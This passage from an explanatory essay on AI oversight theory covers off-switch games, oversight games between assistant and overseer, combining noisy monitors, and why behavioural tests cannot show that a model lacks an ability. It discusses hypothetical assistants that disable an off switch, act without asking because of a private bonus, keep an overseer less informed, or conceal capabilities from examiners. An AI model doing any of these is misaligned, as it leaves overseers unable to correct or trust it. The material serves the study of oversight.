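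Debate is good at finding a false step in an argument where each step follows from others, but here no individual step has to be false. *Recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate work by handling easier parts of the evaluation, also has to combine the parts. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI research than for human research, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. Two debaters that are copies of the same model could both miss an assumption they share.

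One possible reply is that the debaters can argue about the dependence itself. If ten studies use the same questionable method, an opponent gains by pointing this out, and the judge can count them as one. This should work for dependencies that the opponent can recognize and explain. But comparing studies in pairs can miss dependencies that involve three or more. In the coin example, whether the tosses match is independent of each single toss, but the two tosses together determine it. With thousands of studies, a debater could have a vast number of such combinations to check.

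Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on groups of related forecasts whose outcomes are already known, to see whether they can combine dependent evidence correctly. They also suggest asking an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies meant to capture what it established. A second agent would try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, and its success would be the score. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer dependencies to consider, but they would still need to know that the new studies had not inherited the same mistaken assumption.

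## An off switch when the assistant sees more than the person

An overseer can judge a system's answers, and she can also switch the system off if it lets her. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stop her, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing that reason by giving the system the goal of doing what the overseer wants and leaving it uncertain about what that is.

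In the game, the model, here called the assistant, can take an action without consulting the overseer, switch itself off, or ask her and wait. If it asks, she either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Both receive the action's value to her if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the assistant thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the assistant asks first and she knows what she wants, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 6 on average. Free information, such as her answer, never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff.

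The case for asking weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $6-10e$, which is better than acting without asking only if $e$ is below 0.4. An assistant that is 95% sure the action is good should ask only if she errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human error.

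A designer could make the assistant less certain so that it asks the person more often, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. The result also assumes that her answer is the assistant's only source of information about her preferences. If the assistant had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide.

### The file deletion game

In the original game, the overseer knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each party only a partial view of the state. Both still want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, and the overseer reasons perfectly.

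In one of their examples, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

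| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, agreeing would lose her 1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, agreeing would gain her 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best joint plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The overseer then knows that any question is about modern code, and she lets the code run only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

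Under this plan, the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known. This happens even though the assistant shares her goal and she makes no mistakes. If it always asked, she could no longer infer anything about the code from the fact that it asked. If the assistant could also tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and the average payoff would be 2.

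### If one side knows everything the other does

Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the overseer's, there is a best plan in which the assistant always asks the overseer. If the overseer's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is a best plan in which the assistant never asks. In both cases, the better-informed party can make the decision alone, even without knowing the full state.

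Redundancy depends on the joint structure of what the model and the overseer see, so knowing who is more accurate isn't enough. Suppose the model is right about bugs 90% of the time and the overseer 70% of the time, and that releasing a clean program is worth 1 and releasing a buggy one is worth −5. If the model always asks, the overseer has only her own reading. Even when she reads a program as clean, there is a 30% chance it has a bug, so she always refuses, and the average value is 0. If the model never asks and releases the programs it reads as clean, the average value is 0.20.

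Now suppose the model asks only about programs it reads as clean and switches itself off otherwise. If the overseer's reading is a noisy copy of the model's, it adds no information, and the average payoff stays at 0.20. If their errors are independent, the average payoff rises to 0.24, because a program that the model reads as clean and she reads as buggy has a 21% chance of a bug, which is enough for her to refuse it. The model should therefore sometimes ask a less accurate overseer, but not always.

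### Noise that gives people information

For one decision-maker, garbling a signal never helps. For two people who can't talk to each other, garbling a *pair* of signals sometimes does.

In the earlier example, the assistant sees one of two fair coin tosses and the overseer sees the other. An action is worth 2 if the tosses differ and −1 if they match. One optimal plan is for the assistant to act if it sees heads and ask if it sees tails. When asked, the overseer allows the action only if she sees heads. The action then goes ahead unless both coins show tails, so the average payoff is 0.75.

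In a modified version, she sees only the word "same" or "different", and the assistant sees nothing. These new observations are a garbling of the old pair. Yet if the assistant always asks, she can now allow the action exactly when the tosses differ, and the average payoff rises to 1. The garbling destroys information about the individual tosses, but she now knows whether they match, which is all she needs to decide and which neither party knew before.

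A definition of "more informative" for two people therefore has to exclude garblings that pass one person's information to the other. An *independent* garbling randomizes each person's observation using a separate table of probabilities. A *coordinated* garbling first selects a pair of tables by a random draw unrelated to the state, then applies one table to each observation. For example, a coin toss might decide whether both observations arrive intact or both are lost. In both kinds of garbling, neither person's new observation can depend on what the other originally saw.

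Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, compared such pairs of signals by the best payoff that players with a shared goal can achieve using them. They proved that one pair allows at least as high a payoff as another, for every prior and every list of payoffs, exactly when the second pair is a coordinated garbling of the first. Garber and colleagues apply this theorem to the off switch.

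A coordinated garbling can't help because, like a single decision-maker, players with the original signals can imitate the garbled ones. The payoff from the garbled signals is an average over the random draws, so at least one draw gives a payoff at least as high as the average. The players can agree on that draw in advance.

The converse is harder and requires games with more than the off-switch game's two outcomes. With three or more states, comparing signals in two-action problems isn't enough to establish Blackwell's ranking, even for one person.

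### Better information, fewer questions

Better information can't lower the best shared payoff, but it can make the assistant ask less. In a second version of the file game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks half as often.

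Better information can also make the assistant ask more often. In another example, an assistant can only tell "few bugs" from "more than a few", and it asks permission to fix them in a third of cases. After an upgrade lets it tell "some" from "many", it asks in two thirds. Garber and colleagues explain that extra information lets the person and the assistant take the action in combinations of states that they couldn't single out before, and the best new combination may require more questions or fewer.

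Limited communication can also reduce deference. If the assistant can tell the overseer everything it sees, there is a best plan in which it always asks. But the number of questions doesn't rise steadily as the assistant gets more messages to choose from. Here is a simplified version of an example by Garber and colleagues, with twelve equally likely cases. The assistant sees the column, the overseer sees the row, and the numbers are the payoffs from acting:

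| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Row 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the assistant should always ask, and the overseer should agree only in row 4. The average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. With two possible messages, the assistant should use them to distinguish A from B, and act without asking in C. This yields 39/12 = 3.25, while the best plan that always asks yields 38/12. In Garber and colleagues' numbers, always asking does equally well with two messages, but the column for C used here breaks the tie. With three messages, the assistant can name any column, so it should go back to always asking, which yields 43/12 ≈ 3.58. Garber and colleagues can make questions as rare as they like with two messages by making C more common and adjusting the stakes.

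These are constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples do show that giving the overseer more information, or letting the assistant explain more, does not reliably make the assistant ask more often.

### A question as a warning

The best plans require the overseer to infer what the assistant has seen from the fact that it asked. That is demanding because finding the best joint plan is NP-hard in general, so Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who answers from her own observation alone.

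Giving the overseer more information can then lower the shared payoff. Suppose an action is worth 1 in the first of three equally likely situations and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth 2 or −3, depending on a fair coin toss that only the assistant sees. If the overseer can tell all three situations apart, she refuses the action in the second, where it is worth −0.5 on average, and the average payoff across the three situations is 1/3.

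If she can recognize only the third, she allows the action in the other two, and the assistant asks only when the toss is favourable. The payoff is then 1/2, so an assistant acting in her interests would have a reason to keep her less informed.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) works out the damage a less-informed overseer can do when asking questions carries a penalty. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf is sound, while the operator supervising it can't. But the robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents.

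For an operator who does mind, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, and intervening subtracts nothing. If she ignores what a question implies, she will let the robot go ahead even if it asks. The robot foresees this, so it avoids the loss of 100 by not asking, and brings down the stack.

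Suppose instead that the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. An operator who heeds the question then learns that the grab is worth −840 and stops it. The robot loses 100 by asking but avoids the loss of 840 if she heeds the question, so asking is worthwhile if the probability that she will exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. Her initial estimate of the danger doesn't affect this threshold. An operator who ignores the question intervenes only if she already puts the chance of damage above 430/1270, or about 34%.

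Tong calls the avoidable harm between these two rules a "slab". It covers cases where the robot has information about the danger and the person would have done better to listen to it. An interface could reduce this harm by keeping the robot's questions rare and their meaning clear, because a person can't tell which questions signal danger if the robot asks about everything.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents. In 90% of attempts on a damaged shelf, the robot drops something or topples the stack. This never happens on a sound shelf, so she would usually find out that the shelf is damaged after one attempt. The robot could also ask in the first round, knowing that she will ignore it, so that she heeds the warning from the next round on. This beats never asking if the probability that she minds exceeds 12% divided by $\gamma$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the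 weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two approaches.

The robot's interface comes from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), where the assistant chooses between acting and asking, and the overseer chooses between trusting and intervening. She can intervene only if the assistant asks. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an assistant to cross a simulated landscape, then added lava to its usual route. The overseer could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. The assistant and overseer still learned to avoid the lava completely, and each called for intervention in about 28% of steps.

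Overman and Bayati also tested the method on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both roles, so the results don't show how people would respond.

### Without a shared goal

When people want different things, better information can leave them worse off, which never happens to Blackwell's lone decision-maker. Lagziel and colleagues give the example of two banks that must each borrow on one of two days, one good and one bad. If only the first bank knows which day is good, it can expect a profit of \$17.5 million, and the second bank, choosing at random, can expect \$4.5 million. If someone announces the good day, both choose it and earn \$10 million each, which lowers the first bank's expected profit by \$7.5 million and the total by \$2 million.

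Comparing payoffs is therefore no longer a good test of which source is more informative. Lagziel and colleagues rank one public source above another if, in every game, it can reproduce the other's exact set of equilibrium outcomes. They require an exact match because new information might create a bad equilibrium, and the source can't control which equilibrium the players reach.

This ranking also depends on what the players already know. In the bank example, one source always knows which day is good. Another knows which of two economic scenarios holds, but knows the good day only in the second scenario. Neither ranks above the other for someone with no other information. But the banks have their own information, which fills the gaps in either source's full report, so the second source can achieve anything the first can, as long as neither randomizes its announcements.

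If the two sources can randomize, neither ranks above the other. Lagziel and colleagues prove that when the players have no common knowledge that narrows down the state, one randomizing source ranks above another only if it can make every distinction the other can.

The off-switch result still holds when the assistant's goals differ somewhat from the overseer's. Suppose the assistant in the first example receives a private bonus $k$ whenever the action goes ahead. Asking is then worth $0.6(10+k)$ to the assistant and acting is worth $2+k$, so it asks as long as $k$ is below 10. Above that, it would rather go ahead even when the action harms the overseer. In this example, the assistant accepts the off switch only if it would also want to stop whenever the overseer would stop it.

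The overseer may not be able to detect such a bonus. In the first file game, an assistant with a bonus of 2 runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, just as one that shares her goal would. The two assistants behave differently only if they can describe the code. The one that shares her goal then always asks, while the other still runs legacy code without asking, because that is worth 3 to it on average and asking is worth 2.5. So the overseer learns more here from an assistant's failure to ask if it could have described the code. But if the assistant's interests differ enough from hers, she can no longer trust its description, as with the biased advisers in cheap talk.

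Overman and Bayati prove that if the two parties have the same reward, then whenever the assistant gains by acting instead of asking, the overseer gains too. The guarantee weakens quickly without this assumption. If each party's reward also has a private part of at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the assistant can reduce the overseer's total discounted reward by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 40, while a reward of 1 at every step would total 100.

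*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to an agent, whatever the agent's goal. It acknowledges that the strongest reply to its argument is that an uncertain agent has reason to defer to the person, but notes that this reason weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person's decisions are a poor guide to what she wants.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference directly into the assistant's goals instead of relying on that uncertainty. It argues that a small set of such goals is enough in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such deference can lower the overseer's payoff even when the assistant's other goals match hers. In the first file game, an assistant that always asks and can't describe the code earns her 1 on average instead of 1.75.

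## Testing a system that sees more than its examiner

In the off-switch games, each party knows what the other can observe. In practice, an overseer often has to find this out by testing, as when a developer wants evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers have long noticed that such tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The usual explanation is that better prompts or more training might have brought out an ability the test missed. Ahmed Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, gives a different explanation, based on what the examiner can tell apart.

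### Colour and shape

Suppose there are only four inputs: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The examiner sees colour but not shape, while the model sees both. Mahran describes each party by a *partition*, which groups together the inputs that party can't tell apart. The examiner's partition has two groups, the red shapes and the blue shapes, and the model's has four, with one input in each. One partition is *finer* than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, plus at least one more.

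A partition is a signal without noise. If the four inputs are the states, the rows of the examiner's table are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The model's table has a separate column for each input. Merging its first two columns and its last two gives the examiner's table, so her signal is a deterministic garbling of the model's.

A party with a finer partition always knows what a party with a coarser one sees. With noisy signals, the party with the higher-ranked signal may not know what the other sees, because that depends on how the two signals are jointly distributed. Since a finer partition always reveals what the coarser one shows, it also satisfies the stricter ranking of Brooks and colleagues, which holds whatever other information the parties have.

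The theory's only axiom is that a party responds in the same way to any two inputs in the same group, since it can't tell them apart.

### A floor but no ceiling

A test specifies which replies are acceptable for each input. The examiner can grade the test only if inputs that look the same to her have the same acceptable replies. For example, if she can see an object's colour but not its shape, she can grade replies to "What colour is it?" but not to "What shape is it?"

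Suppose the examiner gives the colour test to a model that sees shape but not colour. The red circle and the blue circle look the same to this model, so it gives them the same reply. No reply is right for both, so if she asks about both circles, the model must get at least one wrong. The failure shows her that the model misses a distinction she can draw, but she learns nothing from it about shape, where the model sees more than she does.

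Suppose an examiner sees only colour, while the model she is testing sees both colour and shape. As long as each input has an acceptable reply, the model can pass every test she can grade by ignoring shape and picking a reply that is acceptable for the colour. If she tests every input and the model passes, she learns that it can distinguish everything she can. She doesn't learn whether it can distinguish more, because a model that sees only colour could have given the same replies. More questions about colour won't change this, but an examiner who also sees shape could show that the model distinguishes more.

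A failed test does not show that the model treats two different inputs as the same unless the model was trying to pass and knew what the examiner would accept. To argue from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability, a developer must therefore assume that the model cooperated with the test.

Mahran also gives an example closer to real evaluations. A worked solution contains reasoning that is either valid or flawed, and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possibilities. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into just ten groups. However long her marking scheme is, she can't certify that a model can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. She also can't discover this problem from her results, because a pass looks the same whether or not the judge sees enough.

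In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a theory of incentives on a similar asymmetry, assuming that an AI agent's capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". They ask when a designer can make it worthwhile for the agent both to report honestly and to act as instructed. Such incentives could supply some of the cooperation that a behavioural test has to assume.

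### The echo test

In the *echo test*, the examiner sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to her as the input. If she can't tell circles from squares and sends a red circle, the model can pass by returning a red circle or a red square. The test requires replies to be the same kind of thing as inputs, as they are in systems that read and write text.

A model can pass the echo test on every input if and only if it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the examiner distinguishes. If it merges two inputs that she distinguishes, it gives the same reply to both, and that reply can't look like both inputs to her. Otherwise, each group of inputs it merges lies inside a group that she merges, so it can reply with a standard example from her group.

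No other test she can grade certifies more about what the model can distinguish. A model that can pass the echo test has enough information to pass all her other tests, so passing one of those can't rule out any partition that the echo test leaves open. Other tests may certify less. If the inputs also included green shapes, a model that merged blue and green could pass the test "Is it red?" but would fail the echo test.

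### What a model says about itself

An examiner might ask the model which inputs it can tell apart. If the model falsely answers that it can tell two inputs apart, an examiner who can do so can expose the error by giving it the echo test on both.

If a model says that it can't tell circles from squares, no test of its behaviour is sure to refute the claim, even if the claim is false. A model that can tell them apart can give exactly the same replies as one that can't. It might slip and treat a circle and a square differently, but the examiner can't count on that, so she can't rely on the model's claim.

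Even an honest model can't report all its blind spots. An observer who sees only colour has the same experience when shown a red circle as when shown a red square, and can learn what it missed only from someone who can tell the shapes apart. Likewise, the examiner can't tell from her own judgement whether she sees enough to run the test. Someone else could check her, but that person's judgement would have limits too.

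### When another monitor helps

Two monitors together separate a pair of inputs if either of them does, so a second monitor helps only if it separates a pair that the first one merges. For the examiner who sees colour, another monitor that sees colour adds nothing. Adding one that recognizes only red circles gives three groups, and adding one that sees only shape gives all four. In the example of worked solutions, a monitor that reads only the reasoning has just two groups alone, but adding it raises the number of groups from ten to twenty.

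Adding monitors therefore helps only if they differ in the distinctions they can make. Running one language-model judge many times adds no new distinctions, although averaging its votes may reduce random errors, which the theory doesn't cover. Different judges that make similar mistakes probably add few new ones.

More than one kind of monitor may supply the information an examiner lacks. The examiner who sees colour could identify all four inputs with a monitor for shape, or with one that reports only whether the input belongs to the pair "red circle, blue square". Neither monitor's partition of the inputs is finer than the other's. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) makes the general point that there may be no single least informative signal that completes what someone already knows.

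Processing a monitor's record more cleverly cannot add information that the monitor failed to capture, so getting that information requires a new monitor. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, considers a designer who can summarize, randomize or withhold the evidence from a fixed monitor before using it to decide an AI agent's future permissions. The signals the designer can produce are exactly the garblings of the original one, which follows almost directly from the definition. In practice, if a monitor records only final answers, no summary or dashboard built from its record can show whether the reasoning was valid.

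Tian also shows that a more informative monitor never lowers the best payoff the designer can achieve, provided the designer can freely discard information. But using all the information isn't always best, because what the designer reveals or acts on affects how the agent will be treated later, and therefore what the agent gains from its behaviour now.

### More distinctions and better decisions

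A monitor can help the overseer distinguish inputs she couldn't tell apart before without improving any decision she faces. If her payoff depends only on colour, a monitor for shape has no value to her.

A monitor that never changes an overseer's decision when used alone may still be useful alongside another. Suppose half of all programs have a bug, missing a bug has a loss of 1, and a false alarm has a loss of 3. The overseer should block a program only if her belief that it has a bug is above 0.75. A monitor that is right 70% of the time can raise her belief only to 0.7, so she lets every program through and her expected loss is 0.50. With two such monitors whose errors are independent, two reports of a bug raise her belief to 0.84. She then blocks those programs, and her expected loss falls to 0.39. If the second monitor just copies the first, her belief still can't rise above 0.7 and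 her expected loss stays at 0.50.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general version for monitors whose errors are independent given the state. If no reading from one monitor would change the decision by itself, consulting it can't reduce the expected value of another. An overseer who tests her monitors one at a time and drops those that never change her decisions may therefore discard useful ones.

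### Combining noisy monitors

The parties' partitions can always be combined into one that puts two inputs in the same group exactly when every party does. Mathematicians call this combined partition the *join*.

The tables of noisy signals don't determine a combination in this way. Take the overseer's 70% accurate reading and the alarm that fires on half of the buggy programs and no clean ones. With a loss of 1 for either mistake, their expected losses when used alone are 0.30 and 0.25. What she can achieve with both depends on the joint structure:

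| How the two are related | Belief in a bug if the alarm is silent and she reads "bug" | Belief if the alarm is silent and she reads "clean" | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm fires only where she reads "bug" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Errors independent given the state | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| The alarm catches every bug she misses | 0.625 | 0 | 0.15 |

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies how well someone can do in the worst case when she knows each source's table but not how the sources are correlated. With two states and two actions, she can't do better than to follow the best single source and ignore the rest. Here that means following the alarm, which guarantees a loss of 0.25. If she assumed the errors were independent, she would also block programs whenever her own reading was "bug", and in the first row she would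 lose 0.30.

With more actions, using several sources can improve the guarantee. In an example by de Oliveira and colleagues, patients have either Covid or flu, and doctors know how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often it causes both. Each disease has its own treatment, which harms patients who have the other disease. A cough is the better guide to whether to give the Covid treatment, and a fever is the better guide for the flu treatment. Basing each decision on its better guide guarantees an average payoff of 17, compared with 15 from basing both on the same symptom.

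### Three monitors with no least combination

If the alarm fires only where the overseer reads "bug", combining the two signals gives their *least upper bound* in the Blackwell order. The combined signal ranks above both, and any other signal that ranks above both also ranks above the combined one. With two states, a least upper bound always exists. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that with three or more states, one may not exist.

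Their construction can be put in terms of bugs. Suppose a program has a bug in exactly one of three modules, and a separate monitor watches each module. Each monitor reports a bug with probability 5/6 if the bug is in its own module and 1/3 if it is elsewhere. Here are two signals, X and Y, each with three possible readings:

| Location of the bug | Probabilities of X's readings 1, 2, 3 | Probabilities of Y's readings 1, 2, 3 |
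|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Module B | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Module C | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

Both signals rank above all three monitors. Someone who sees X can imitate module A's monitor by reporting a bug on every reading of 2 and on half the readings of 1. Someone who sees Y can use the same rule with 1 and 2 swapped. Similar rules work for the other two modules.

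Neither X nor Y ranks above the other, so a least upper bound for the three monitors would have to be a garbling of both X and Y and still rank above every monitor. No signal meets both conditions. To see why, note that each yes-or-no rule a signal allows can be plotted as a point in three dimensions, using its probability of "yes" in each of the three states. The rules allowed by any one signal form a solid whose flat faces are symmetric about their centres, as parallelograms are. The least upper bound's solid would have to be the overlap of X's and Y's solids, but that overlap has triangular faces, which lack this symmetry.

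The overseer can't work out what the three monitors' outputs reveal together from their separate tables alone, because she also needs to know how the monitors' errors are related. Partitions avoid this problem because they specify which group each party will see for every input. She could describe noisy monitors by partitions too, if she counted the source of each monitor's noise as part of the input. But to write those partitions down, she would still have to know how the errors are related.

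### How far the assumptions hold

Mahran's theory assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that sees only shape could guess colours by tossing a coin and be right about both the red circle and the blue circle a quarter of the time. Mahran proves that no method of guessing gives a better chance of passing the echo test on two inputs that the model merges and the examiner separates. If the examiner tests each input $m$ times, the chance of passing every time is at most $4^{-m}$, which is less than one in a million for ten repetitions. This bound requires independent replies, so it doesn't cover a model that remembers earlier questions.

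Randomness also makes failures harder to interpret. A model that recognizes colours correctly 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in twenty questions. If one mistake counts as failure, the examiner would conclude that the model can't tell red from blue, although it usually can. She would learn more from how often it gives each reply, but then she needs tables of probabilities again. Mahran leaves open how well the results extend to such imperfect perception.

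The examiner must also test every input, which is impossible for a system that accepts any text. If a model merges only one pair, it may fail on a single input, and a random sample of 1% of all inputs has a 1% chance of including that input. Passing on a sample gives a lower bound only for the inputs in the sample. Mahran doesn't calculate how many tests the examiner would need to find a merged pair.

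Like Blackwell's theorem, the theory ignores limits on computation. A model "can" pass a test if it has enough information, whether or not it can work out the replies. In this sense, any model that reads all of a 600-digit number can pass a test that requires the number's factors.

The echo test shows as much as any test can about what a model can distinguish, but very little about its competence. A model that passes the factoring test has found the factors, while one that passes the echo test may only have repeated the number. To mark every proof correctly, a model must be able to tell valid proofs from flawed ones, but it may have that ability and still mark them wrongly.

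This matters for language models because any system that can copy its input word for word separates every input from every other, so it will pass every echo test even if it understands nothing. Mahran accepts this consequence and treats such a system's wrong answers as failures of competence. The theory therefore explains little about why today's language models fail at tasks when they have read the whole prompt. The lack of a ceiling is more relevant to them, because a model that reads everything its examiner reads may be able to do more than her tests reveal. To measure competence, Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase instead of a copy, but the theory doesn't show which such test would certify the most.
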